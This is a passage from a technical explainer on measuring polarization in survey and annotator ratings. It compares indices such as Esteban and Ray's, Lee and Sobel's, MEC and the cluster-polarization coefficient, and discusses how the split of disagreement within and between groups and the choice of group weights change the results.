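These axioms allow only values of $a$ from 0.25 to 1. The upper limit follows from the effect of squeezing a population toward its centre. Halving everyone's distance from the centre halves the distance between any two people and doubles the density, so the index changes by a factor of $2^{a-1}$. Above $a=1$, the index would rise when a population drew closer together around a single view. At $a=1$, a single cluster scores the same however tight it is. Near the lower end, the index behaves too much like the mean difference, which falls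 when the outer clusters tighten.

Each value of $a$ ranks all distributions, but different values give different rankings. Duclos and colleagues describe the choice of $a$ as an open question. They decline to settle it with more axioms because they do not think a satisfactory measure must be unaffected by squeezes.

### Distance from an even split at the poles

Another approach measures how far a population is from the distribution that nearly everyone regards as the most polarized, with half the people at each end of the scale. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (Lee and Sobel, 2024) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution into another. To reach the even split, the half with the lower answers moves to the bottom of the scale and the other half moves to the top.

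If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and $m$ is the distance that a person has to move, the index is

$$I_r = 1-\left(2\times\text{average of }m^r\right)^{1/r}$$

The researcher chooses $r$, usually 1 or 2. In D, 40 of the 90 people at the bottom would have to cross the whole scale, so the average distance is 0.4 and $I_1$ is 0.2. In B the average distance is 0.2 and $I_1$ is 0.6, so B scores well above D.

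Lee and Sobel want a polarization index to rise when people spread outward from the centre and when people on the same side move closer together. Variance fails the second requirement because it falls when a camp tightens. Their own index meets it only weakly at $r=1$, where tightening a camp around its average leaves the score unchanged, but at $r=2$ the same tightening raises the score.

They applied the index to an online survey in 11 countries, which asked people how far they agreed that governments should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. The United Kingdom and the United States were the most polarized, and China, India and France the least. France was more polarized than China at $r=1$ but less so at $r=2$. French answers clustered mainly near complete disagreement, whereas Chinese answers clustered on both sides of the median, which raises the index only at $r=2$.

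*Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) measures polarization by the least total movement needed to bring everyone to a single position. Suppose 20 people are at 0, 30 at 0.8 and 50 at 1. Moving everyone to 0.8, a median, requires the least total movement, which is 20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 26.

The two ideas are the same measure in their simplest forms. Aranda and colleagues prove that the effort needed to reach consensus and the effort needed to reach an even split at the poles add up to half the number of people. In the example, consensus takes an effort of 26, and an even split takes 24 (moving the 30 people from 0.8 to 0), for a total of 50. Lee and Sobel's index at $r=1$ is therefore twice the effort to consensus per person, or twice the average distance from the median.

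In this simple form the measure contains no identification, and it fails Esteban and Ray's first axiom. Aranda and colleagues add two exponents, $s$ for the size of a camp and $b$ for distance:

$$\text{MEC}_{s,b} = \min_y \sum_i p_i^{\,s}\,|y_i-y|^{\,b}$$

All three axioms hold when $s$ is greater than 1. The distance exponent affects where the meeting point falls. If 49 people stand at one pole and 52 at the other, $s=b=1$ puts the consensus that takes the least effort at the majority's pole, so all 49 would have to move there. Aranda and colleagues call this sociologically doubtful. With both exponents at 2, the meeting point moves to 0.53. Even then, it is only the point of least effort, and developers should not mistake it for a fair compromise, because Aranda and colleagues prove that the smaller of two unequal camps always supplies more of the effort.

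### Weights from expert judgments

Koudenburg and colleagues based their polarization index on expert judgments rather than axioms. They showed 60 researchers who had published on polarization 15 histograms of opinions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and asked them to score how polarized each one was from 0 to 100. They dropped two respondents who seemed to have misunderstood the task and fitted the index to the average scores of the other 58.

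The index counts pairs of people with different answers and gives each kind of pair a weight. Pairs on the same side of the neutral midpoint received a weight of zero, as did pairs in which one person was neutral. A pair who chose 1 and 5 had a fixed weight of 1.98, which makes the maximum score 100. The experts' scores implied 1.35 for answers three points apart and 1.07 for a pair who chose 2 and 4. If $n_i$ people out of $n$ chose answer $i$, the formula is

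$$P = \frac{2.14\,n_2n_4 + 2.70\,(n_1n_4+n_2n_5) + 3.96\,n_1n_5}{0.0099\,n^2}$$

B scores 46 and D scores 36. Koudenburg and colleagues compare their index to Esteban and Ray's, but theirs has no term for identification. It measures pairwise disagreement, using a distance taken from experts. The omission is odd because the experts mentioned clustering most when they explained their judgments. Two coders read the explanations of 44 experts and found clustering in 77 or 82 percent of them, depending on the coder, but balance between the sizes of the camps in only 16 or 23 percent.

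The predictions missed the experts' average scores by about 7.6 points, compared with 14.3 for Esteban and Ray's index at $a=1$. But that index does not run from 0 to 100, so part of its error comes from the difference in scale. Comparing the order of the 15 histograms is fairer. Aranda and colleagues did this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Esteban and Ray's index reached about 0.89 at $a=0.8$ but only 0.52 at $a=1.6$. MEC also reached about 0.89, with $s=2$ and $b=1.15$, but those exponents came from a search for the best match to the same ranking. Fifteen histograms are too few to show that either index would do as well on new ones.

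The expert index is also limited to scales with a neutral midpoint, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", where people above and below the midpoint are on opposite sides. A scale of harmfulness from benign to maximum harm has no such point. If half the raters called a response very poor and the other half average, the expert index would be zero, although a developer would probably want to know about the disagreement.

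### Three camps, a small extreme camp and a unanimous extreme

The table applies each measure to the four distributions from the opening example and to one with three equal camps. MEC scores are given as shares of the MEC score for C. The measures use different units, so only the order within a row is meaningful.

| Measure | A (everyone at 3) | B (even spread) | C (half at 1, half at 5) | D (90 at 1, ten at 5) | A third each at 1, 3 and 5 |
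|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esteban and Ray, $a=0$ | 0 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 0.72 | 1.78 |
| Esteban and Ray, $a=1$ | 0 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Lee and Sobel, $r=1$ | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Lee and Sobel, $r=2$ | 0.29 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| MEC, $s=2$, $b=1.15$ | 0 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Koudenburg and colleagues | 0 | 46 | 100 | 36 | 44 |

The indexes differ on whether three camps, one of them in the middle, are more polarized than an even spread. Esteban and Ray's index at $a=1$ and this version of MEC give the three camps nearly twice the score of the even spread. The expert index scores the even spread slightly higher, because people who chose 2 and 4 in B add to the index and the middle camp does not. Lee and Sobel's index ranks the two differently at $r=1$ and $r=2$. A measure of how close raters are to splitting in two does not reliably show whether they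 form distinct camps when there may be more than two.

Some polarization measures fall when a small extreme camp begins to form. Suppose 40 people rate a response 2 and 60 rate it 4, and one of the 60 then moves to 5. Pairwise disagreement, Lee and Sobel's index and the expert index all rise slightly. Esteban and Ray's index at $a=1$ falls from 0.480 to 0.476, because the main camp has lost a member and one person at 5 has almost no identification. It returns to its old level only after about 31 people have moved. MEC with both exponents at 2 also falls at first, and Aranda and colleagues calculate that its tipping point comes after about 17 people. At $b=1.15$, one person's move leaves MEC almost unchanged. Someone looking for early signs of a radical minority could therefore see a falling score and draw the wrong conclusion.

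The last case is a population that unanimously holds an extreme view. Social psychologists once used "polarization" for a group that moves together toward one end of a scale, but all the measures in the table score such a population as zero. The experts agreed, but Koudenburg and colleagues had told them in advance that unanimity at an extreme scores 0 and an even split at the extremes scores 100, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

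At $r=2$, Lee and Sobel's index gives A a score of 0.29 and D only 0.11, even though everyone in A agrees on the middle position. Lee and Sobel defend making the score depend on where people agree by citing research in which extreme opinions were more stable than moderate ones. That is a reason to care about where a consensus lies, but this dependence makes the index unsuitable for finding disagreement among annotators. A developer who sorted responses by it would inspect some that everyone found middling before others that a tenth of people strongly supported and the rest rejected.

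All the measures give their highest score to an even split at the extremes, and all except Lee and Sobel's index at $r=2$ give every full consensus a score of zero. They differ in how they rank B against D, and three camps against an even spread. No set of axioms has settled these cases, and Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, who widened the family of measures, call for new axioms to narrow it.

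## Disagreement within groups and between groups

The polarization indices use only the number of people who gave each answer, so they cannot show whether disagreement is related to membership in a known group. To find out, a researcher has to separate disagreement within groups from disagreement between them.

### Splitting the variance

Variance allows an exact separation. Let $x$ be one person's answer, $\mu$ the average of all answers, and $\mu_g$ the average in that person's group $g$. The gap between the answer and the overall average has two parts:

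$$x-\mu=(x-\mu_g)+(\mu_g-\mu)$$

Squaring this gives the two squared parts plus a cross term, $2(x-\mu_g)(\mu_g-\mu)$. Within a group, $\mu_g-\mu$ is the same for everyone and $x-\mu_g$ averages to zero, so the cross term disappears when we average over people. If $q_g$ is the share of people in group $g$ and $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of their answers, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\sum_g q_g\,\sigma_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g q_g\,(\mu_g-\mu)^2}_{\text{between groups}}$$

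The between-group share is the between-group part divided by the total variance. In the earlier example of an even spread divided by age, younger people gave an average rating of 2.52 and older people 3.48. Each group's average is 0.48 away from the overall average of 3, so the between-group part is 0.48², or 0.23. Dividing that by the total variance of 2.00 gives a share of about 12 percent. The other 88 percent is disagreement among people in the same age group.

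Suppose that two groups of equal size vote on a response, and that 20 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other approve of it. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share who approve. Overall approval is 50 percent, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance within each group is 0.16. Each group's average is 0.3 away from the overall average, so the between-group variance is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, or 36 percent of the total.

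A gap of 60 points leaves 64 percent of the variance within groups, partly because each vote is either 0 or 1. Members of the less approving group, whose votes averaged 0.2, could not gather around that average as people can on a rating scale. If the groups had instead given average ratings of 2 and 4, both might have been unanimous, and the between-group share would have been 100 percent. Squaring the gap also shrinks the contribution of moderate gaps. With overall approval at 50 percent, a gap of 20 points gives a between-group share of only 4 percent, and the share doesn't reach half until approval is about 15 percent in one group and 85 percent in the other.

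A share of 36 percent therefore doesn't mean that the groups are nearly alike. Someone who knew only each voter's group could guess 80 percent of the votes correctly, compared with 50 percent for someone who knew nothing about the voters.

### Pairs from the same group and from different groups

Pairwise disagreement under squared distance is twice the variance, so the same split applies to pairs of people. In the voting example, two members of the same group differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two members of different groups differ with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Half of all random pairs come from the same group, so overall disagreement is the average of 0.32 and 0.68, which is 0.50, or twice the variance of 0.25.

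| Approval in the two groups | Disagreement within a group | Disagreement across groups | Excess | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% and 60% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 20% and 80% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 36% |
| 10% and 90% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 64% |
| 0% and 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The excess is the disagreement across groups minus the average disagreement within them. Under squared distance, it equals the squared gap between the two group averages. The excess matches the between-group share in this table only because overall approval is 50 percent in every row.

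Disagreement across groups is, on its own, a poor sign of division between them, because it is also high when every group is split in the same way. Suppose half of each group approves of response X, while nobody in one group and 40 percent of the other approve of response Y. Disagreement across groups is higher for X (0.50) than for Y (0.40), although only Y divides the groups from each other. Members of the same group also disagree about X half the time, so disagreement across groups does not exceed disagreement within them. For Y, disagreement within the groups averages 0.24, so the excess is 0.16.

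Small groups need the correction for self-pairings, applied to each group separately. If two groups of five people are drawn from a population in which half approve, disagreement between groups will average 0.50, but uncorrected disagreement within groups will average 0.40. The excess of 0.10 comes entirely from pairing people with themselves.

### Equal averages can hide a difference

The variance split only detects differences between group averages. Suppose all 50 younger people rate a response 3, while 25 older people rate it 1 and the other 25 rate it 5. Both groups average 3, so the between-group share is zero, although the younger people are unanimous and the older people are as divided as possible. Yes/no votes don't have this problem, because a group's approval rate determines its whole distribution of votes.

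Rizzo and Székely (2010), in *DISCO analysis*, showed that the split into within-group and between-group parts still works when the distance is raised to any power above 0 and up to 2, instead of being squared. For two groups, their measure of the difference is

$$\mathcal{E}=2\,E|X-Y|^{\alpha}-E|X-X'|^{\alpha}-E|Y-Y'|^{\alpha}$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are answers from two random members of one group, $Y$ and $Y'$ are answers from two random members of the other, $E$ means the average, and $\alpha$ is the power. The result is twice the excess. It is zero at $\alpha=2$ whenever the group averages are equal, but at any lower power it is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions.

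Absolute distance, where $\alpha$ is 1, therefore detects the difference in the age example. People from different age groups are always two points apart. Two younger people are zero points apart and two older people are two points apart on average, so the average distance within groups is 1.0 and the excess is 1.0. The between-group part is now a third of all pairwise disagreement instead of none.

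A positive excess under absolute distance could mean that the groups favour opposite answers, or only that one group is more divided than the other. A developer who wants to know whether the groups favour opposite answers should also look at each group's average.

Groups can also differ by chance, so Rizzo and Székely use a permutation test. They shuffle the group labels among the people, recalculate the ratio of between-group to within-group disagreement, and repeat this many times (a textbook they cite recommends 99 to 999). If few of the shuffled datasets give a ratio as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

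### The cluster-polarization coefficient

Political scientists have mostly measured polarization without separating disagreement within groups from disagreement between them. Mehlhaff (2023), in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, reviewed 322 articles from eight political science journals. About 57 percent used some measure of distance, such as the gap between group averages, and 14 percent used variance. Neither measure rises when the members of each group become more alike, as a measure of polarization should. Suppose one group's ratings are spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, and the other's over 3, 4 and 5. If everyone then moves to their own group's average, the groups no longer overlap, but the gap between the averages stays at 2 and the variance falls from 1.67 to 1.00.

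Mehlhaff's cluster-polarization coefficient (CPC) rises from 0.60 to 1 in this case. Let TSS be the sum of squared distances from every answer to the overall average, and WSS the sum of squared distances from every answer to its own group's average. Then

$$\text{CPC}=1-\frac{\text{WSS}}{\text{TSS}}$$

For one question and known groups, this is the between-group share. The general version adds the squared distances over several questions. Mehlhaff also gives a formula for the coefficient based on group averages, but it omits the number of people in each group, so the version above is safer to use.

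Like the uncorrected excess, the coefficient is too high in small samples. If $n$ people fall into $K$ groups that have nothing to do with their answers, the coefficient for one question will still average $(K-1)/(n-1)$. With 20 annotators in four groups, that is 16 percent. Mehlhaff's correction brings this average down to zero. For one question it is

$$\text{CPC}_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-\text{CPC})\,\frac{n-1}{n-K}$$

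The correction is small for the 100 people divided by age, lowering the share from 11.5 to 10.6 percent. It is much larger when an analyst divides a few dozen annotators into many small categories.

Mehlhaff tested the coefficient on simulated populations of 1,000 people in two, three or four bell-shaped clusters. In some simulations the clusters moved apart while their spread stayed fixed, and in others they tightened while their centres stayed fixed. Mehlhaff used each measure to rank the populations from least to most polarized, and compared the ranking with the known order. In a separate test, 495 online workers each compared 20 pairs of graphs from a set of 50. Each graph showed two clusters, and both the distance between the clusters and their spread varied across the set. Mehlhaff combined the workers' judgments into a single ranking. The table gives Spearman's correlation for each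 test. It is 1 when two rankings have the same order, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The simulation results in the table are for two clusters on one question.

| Test | Gap between averages | Variance | CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: clusters move apart | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Simulation: clusters tighten | 0.008 | −0.966 | 0.997 |
| Ranking by 495 human coders | 0.207 | 0.003 | 0.953 |

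The coefficient tracked distance slightly less well than the other two measures, but it was the only one to track tightening correctly. However, the simulations assume that tightening raises polarization, which the coefficient was built to reflect. The human test is not independent evidence either, because Mehlhaff told the workers that polarization means similarity within parties and distance between them, and let them take part only if they answered three screening questions correctly. The graphs also showed the two clusters in blue and red, as Democrats and Republicans. The results show that the coefficient matches this definition well, but not that people would choose the definition themselves.

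Because the coefficient is a ratio, it also loses information about the size of the disagreement. If everyone in one group rates a response 3 and everyone in the other rates it 4, the coefficient is 1, just as it is for ratings of 1 and 5. The total variance is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second, so reports should include both the coefficient and the total variance. In Mehlhaff's simulations, too, the coefficient hardly changed with the distance between clusters once the clusters were very tight. Extreme outliers can also dominate the coefficient, although this is less of a concern on a five-point scale than for unbounded data.

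### Camps that clustering creates

Mehlhaff (2025) provides software that calculates the coefficient either for groups the researcher supplies or for camps that a clustering algorithm finds in the answers. The two results have very different interpretations. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This tends to make the variance within camps as small as possible, and therefore the coefficient as large as possible.

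The effect is large in distribution B, where 20 people gave each rating from 1 to 5. The best division into two camps separates ratings 1 and 2 from 3, 4 and 5 (or, equally well, 1, 2 and 3 from 4 and 5). This gives a coefficient of 0.75, even though the distribution has no gap, compared with 0.12 when the same 100 ratings were divided by age. Dividing the ratings into three camps would raise the coefficient to 0.90. On a single yes/no question, two camps always give a coefficient of 1, because one contains everyone who said yes and the other everyone who said no.

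Neither safeguard for known groups solves this problem. The small-sample correction only lowers 0.75 to 0.747, because it assumes the groups were formed without using the answers. A permutation test would give overwhelming evidence of a difference, because the algorithm assigned the labels to make the groups differ.

Another problem with letting the algorithm choose the sizes of the camps is that the coefficient can rise when most of the disagreement disappears. Suppose 49 people are at 1, 49 are at 5 and two are at 11. k-means separates the people at 1 from everyone else, and the coefficient is 0.87. If the 98 people at 1 and 5 then agree on 3, the two people at 11 become their own camp and the coefficient rises to 1.

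Equal Size Binary Grouping avoids this by always forming two camps of the same size. For one question, it divides people at the median. In the example, the between-camp share then falls from 84 percent to 2 percent when the 98 people agree. But the method doesn't try to find real camps. In distribution D, where 90 people chose 1 and ten chose 5, it would put 40 of the people who chose 1 in the same camp as the ten who chose 5. Its developers interpret their measure as the difficulty of moving a population into two equal, opposed camps, so it is useful for measuring distance from an even split but not for identifying who is on which side. It also doesn't protect against finding camps in an even spread, since it gives B a between-camp share of 72 percent.

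*A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) always divides people into two camps but lets the camps vary in size. It reports the distance between the camps, the spread within them and the equality of their sizes separately, which makes cases like the one above easier to recognize. k-means assigns everyone to a camp, including people in the middle. Young and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a large centre makes a society less polarized and an analysis should not discard it. However, the method assumes that there are two camps rather than finding them in the data.

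### Checking whether the camps are real

Two statistics are meant to show, in a single number, whether the distribution of answers has two peaks. The bimodality coefficient is (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis. *Democracy and polarization in the National Assembly of the Republic of Korea* (2021) treats 5/9 (about 0.56) as the borderline between one peak and two, because an even spread along a continuous scale has that value. Van der Eijk's coefficient of agreement, described in *Quantifying Polarization* (2025), is 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when answers are evenly spread, and −1 when people split equally between the two ends of the scale.

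| Number of people at ratings 1 to 5 | Bimodality coefficient | Van der Eijk's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 (one peak) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 (B) | 0.59 | 0 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 (C) | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 75, 0, 0, 0, 25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90, 0, 0, 0, 10 (D) | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Both statistics can mislead. An even spread of answers on a five-point scale exceeds the usual threshold for the bimodality coefficient, because that threshold comes from a continuous scale. Lee and Sobel object that the bimodality coefficient can give equal scores to samples that are not equally polarized. Van der Eijk's coefficient is 0 for an even spread, but it is also 0 for a 75 to 25 split between the extremes, because the agreement within the majority offsets the disagreement between the two sides. *Quantifying Polarization* incorrectly states that only an even spread gives 0. For one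 question with five possible answers, a count of each answer is more informative than either statistic.

A more general check is to compare the results with data that contain no camps. The analyst simulates answers with an even spread or a single peak, using the same scale and number of people, and runs the same clustering on them. A coefficient of 0.75 from real ratings is weak evidence of camps if the simulated ratings also give 0.75. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, showed the need for such a baseline in research on social networks. All eight measures they examined of how far a network divides into two sides gave high scores to random networks that resembled real ones in their density and in how many connections each member had.

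*Mathematical measures of societal polarisation* (2022) notes that results can vary between algorithms, so the choice of algorithm needs checking too. The paper warns against relying on the number of clusters, since a population with several clusters may be close to consensus if one cluster contains 85 percent of the people.

Repeating the analysis on a new sample is necessary but isn't enough to show that the camps are real. If people were evenly spread along a slider, k-means would split them near the middle every time, so the same two artificial camps would reappear. A stronger test forms the camps from one set of answers, then measures the between-camp share of disagreement on answers that weren't used to form them. That share can turn out to be low, as it can for age groups.

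### From a group difference to a cause

Even with known groups, a high between-group share doesn't show that group membership causes the disagreement. Suppose 80 younger and 80 older people vote on an AI model's response about assisted dying, and 80 percent of the younger people and 20 percent of the older people approve. The between-group share for age is 36 percent. If approval depends only on religion, which the dataset doesn't record, this share reflects religious differences between the two age groups.

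| | Not religious | Religious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people who approve | 63 of 70 | 1 of 10 | 64 of 80 |
| Older people who approve | 9 of 10 | 7 of 70 | 16 of 80 |

In both age groups, 90 percent of nonreligious people and 10 percent of religious people approve of the response. Age predicts votes in this sample only because fewer of the younger people are religious. A developer who concluded that older users dislike the response would be badly wrong about those who are not religious. Religion might also stand in for something else, such as having cared for a dying relative, so adding one more label to the dataset would not necessarily reveal the cause.

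People's opinions can also affect which group they join. Young and colleagues point out that the gap between political parties can widen without anyone changing their mind, if people move to the party that already shares their views. Suppose two parties have 50 members each, and a policy is supported by 30 members of the first and 20 of the second. The between-group share is 4 percent. If ten opponents in the first party swap places with ten supporters in the second, support becomes 40 out of 50 in the first and 10 out of 50 in the second. The share rises to 36 percent, even though the same 50 people support the policy. Pattison (2025), who splits disagreement in US survey data by party in *Public Ideological Polarization*, gives the same warning about these results. Age groups don't have this problem, because people's opinions don't affect their age.

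A low between-group share of the variance doesn't rule out an effect of group membership either. If being older made religious people more approving and other people less approving, the two effects could cancel and leave no average difference between the age groups. People also answer inconsistently from one occasion to the next, which adds to the variance within groups and lowers the share even when the groups really differ.

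Random assignment gives much better evidence when researchers can control what defines the groups. A developer could randomly give half its annotators one set of instructions and the other half another, then compare their ratings of the same responses. The halves would differ in religion, age and experience only by chance, so a between-group share well above what shuffling the group labels produces would be evidence that the instructions changed the ratings. Researchers can't randomly assign age or nationality, so the between-group share for those groups only describes where the disagreement lies.

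## How group size and weighting change the result

The between-group share depends on how many people belong to each group, as well as on how far apart the groups are. Let one group contain a share $q$ of the people and the other a share $1-q$, with a gap of $\Delta$ between their averages. The overall average is $(1-q)\Delta$ away from the first group's average and $q\Delta$ away from the second's, so the between-group part of the variance is

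$$q(1-q)^2\Delta^2+(1-q)q^2\Delta^2=q(1-q)\Delta^2$$

A given gap between two groups adds most to the total when the groups are equal in size, where $q(1-q)$ is 0.25. If one group has 5 percent of the people, $q(1-q)$ is only 0.0475. Two people drawn at random then come from different groups 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for equal groups, so a conflict between the groups adds little to the total.

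In an earlier example, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group approved of a response, and the between-group share of the variance was 36 percent. If the group with 80 percent approval is only 5 percent of the population, overall approval is 23 percent and the total variance is 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177. The between-group part is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.6² = 0.017, or about 10 percent of the total. An analyst who weighted the two groups equally would still get 36 percent. People's views and the 60-point gap are the same in both calculations, so a between-group share means little unless the analyst also reports the weights and the group averages.

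### What each weighting answers

The table applies four weightings to this example. The last two rows assume that the response affects members of the minority four times as much as other people, and that members of the minority use the system half as often.

| Weighting | Minority's weight | Overall approval | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 5% | 23% | 10% |
| One group, one vote | 50% | 50% | 36% |
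| By how much people are affected | 17% | 30% | 24% |
| By use | 3% | 22% | 5% |

Weighting people equally shows how much of the population's disagreement follows group lines. The main appeal is political equality, since nobody's opinion counts for more because of the group a researcher put them in. Equal weighting also doesn't require the majority to always get its way. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, criticize conventional preference learning for often favouring more widely held opinions, and propose aligning a model with each preference in proportion to its share of the population. However, a small group can have very little effect on the measure. A 60-point gap between a 5 percent minority and everyone else produces the same between-group share as a gap of about 31 points between two equal halves of the population.

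Population weights also require a choice of population. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 AI models in conversation. They sought similar numbers of comparisons from each of 22 demographic groups, then weighted the results to match census shares. The weights matter because preferences varied with age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

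Even with these weights, the statistical model cannot represent a preference found only among, say, older Black conservatives, because it adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and her co-authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters.

Weighting groups equally shows how far apart they are, regardless of their size. This suits cases where the groups are parties in their own right, such as countries negotiating a shared rule, or where a minority would otherwise be too small to affect the result. The drawback is that individuals count unequally. In the example, each minority member counts 19 times as much as each majority member.

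*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to predict how demographic groups in 131 countries would answer survey questions, then combined the predictions and compared them with real survey results. Equal group weights reduced the error by between 0.5 and 2.9 percent relative to population weights, depending on the language model, even though the surveys were meant to describe populations. The predictions tended to be worse for groups with larger population weights, so equal weights probably helped by reducing the influence of those predictions. The population weights were also approximate, because they treated traits such as age and religion as independent. The result concerns errors in generated opinions and doesn't show how much real groups should count.

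Weighting people's ratings by how much the issue affects them shows how divided the people with the most at stake are. If a response about assisted dying could influence whether people can obtain it, terminally ill people arguably have a stronger claim to be heard than someone with a passing interest. But someone has to decide who is affected and by how much, and this may be what people disagree about in the first place. Supporters of assisted dying might give the most weight to terminally ill people who want the option, while opponents might give it to disabled people who fear pressure to use it.

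Weighting by use shows how often a disagreement would come up in the system's ordinary traffic. It suits a developer who wants to improve as many conversations as possible, and it gives more weight to heavy users, who know the system best. But people who avoid a system because it serves them badly give little or no feedback, and optimizing for those who remain could drive more such people away. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that recommender systems amplify majority preferences and reduce diversity when they pool user feedback.

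Researchers sometimes give more weight to groups that supplied more data. To estimate how often two groups in data from the comparison site LMArena prefer opposite models, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) draws groups in proportion to the number of comparisons they supplied. The paper also analyses votes from Petrova and her colleagues' project, and the four ethnic groups the paper lists each supplied between 1,392 and 14,266 votes. Weighting those groups by votes would make the largest count about ten times as much as the smallest.

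### Leaving group size out of antagonism

In a preliminary draft, *An index of multivariate polarization*, Srisuma and Vesperoni (2015) reject Esteban and Ray's assumption that people identify more strongly with a position that many others share. They find this idea appealing, but point out that large groups can find it harder to act together because each member can leave the work to others. These two effects work in opposite directions, so Srisuma and Vesperoni let the antagonism between two people depend only on the distance between them.

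Their index multiplies together the distances between two people on several attributes, such as income and education, and averages the product over all pairs. Unlike Esteban and Ray's index, it has no exponent to choose, so it always ranks populations the same way.

An index that leaves group size out of antagonism still doesn't weight every group equally, because the number of people in each group determines how many pairs of people cross the divide. If two internally identical groups stand at opposite ends of every attribute, Srisuma and Vesperoni's index is 0.5 when the groups are equal in size but 0.095 when one has 5 percent of the people.

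Ignoring group size also has a drawback. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol proved that an index that does this fails Esteban and Ray's first axiom, under which merging two small neighbouring groups raises polarization. Srisuma and Vesperoni recover part of this idea with their own axiom. Their index can rise when people who already share one attribute become alike on another, even if some distances shrink. This requires two or more attributes, because on a single rating scale their formula becomes the mean difference.

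Identification and collective action mean little for annotators who rate responses on their own, so leaving group size out of the antagonism measure is the simpler choice for their ratings.

### Splitting and merging categories

Equal group weights make the result depend on where the analyst draws the group boundaries. In the example with the 5 percent minority, dividing one of the two groups into three age brackets can change the result, even if every bracket has the same approval rate as the original group.

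| Categories | Approval, population weights | Between-group share, population weights | Approval, equal group weights | Between-group share, equal group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority and majority | 23% | 10% | 50% | 36% |
| Minority, and majority in three parts | 23% | 10% | 35% | 30% |
| Minority in three parts, and majority | 23% | 10% | 65% | 30% |

Under equal group weights, approval of the response rises from 35 percent to 65 percent, though no one changes their answer. An analyst who wanted a particular result could get it by subdividing the group that favours it.

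Population weights limit this problem but don't remove it. Under population weights, splitting a category can't lower the between-group share, and it raises the share when the new categories have different averages. Under equal group weights, the share can rise or fall, as the table shows.

Merging groups can hide one of them. Suppose 90 percent of people belong to a group with 20 percent approval, and two smaller groups, each with 5 percent of people, have approval rates of 80 and 20 percent. If the analyst combines the two small groups as "Other", their approval averages 50 percent. The between-group share falls from 33 to 10 percent under equal group weights, and from about 10 to 5 percent under population weights.

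Real category schemes involve such choices. Petrova and colleagues recorded Hispanic as an ethnic category in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, where the categories were Asian, Black, White and Other. Analysts can guard against choosing categories that favor a particular conclusion by fixing the categories before they look at the answers, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable schemes.

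### Small groups differ by chance

Two groups that hold the same views will still have different averages in a small sample. If the true gap is $\Delta$, the expected squared gap between the sample averages is

$$\Delta^2+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_2}$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of answers in each group and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of raters. In the earlier example of two groups of five with a true approval rate of 50 percent, both variances are 0.25, so the expected squared gap is 0.25/5 + 0.25/5 = 0.10 instead of 0. That is equivalent to a gap of about 32 points. With 50 raters per group it falls to 0.01, or a gap of 10 points.

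When one group is much smaller than the other, equal group weights increase the between-group share that arises by chance. With five raters in one group and 95 in the other, that share is about 1 percent under population weights and about 5 percent under equal group weights.

Analysts can correct the bias by estimating the two chance terms and subtracting them. For yes/no answers, if the observed approval rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$, the corrected squared gap is

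$$(m_1-m_2)^2-\frac{m_1(1-m_1)}{n_1-1}-\frac{m_2(1-m_2)}{n_2-1}$$

This is the same correction as removing pairs that match a person with themselves. If three of five raters approve in one group and two of five in the other, the observed squared gap is 0.04 and the corrected value is 0.04 − 0.06 − 0.06 = −0.08. A negative value means only that the groups differ by less than expected by chance. Analysts averaging over many responses should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

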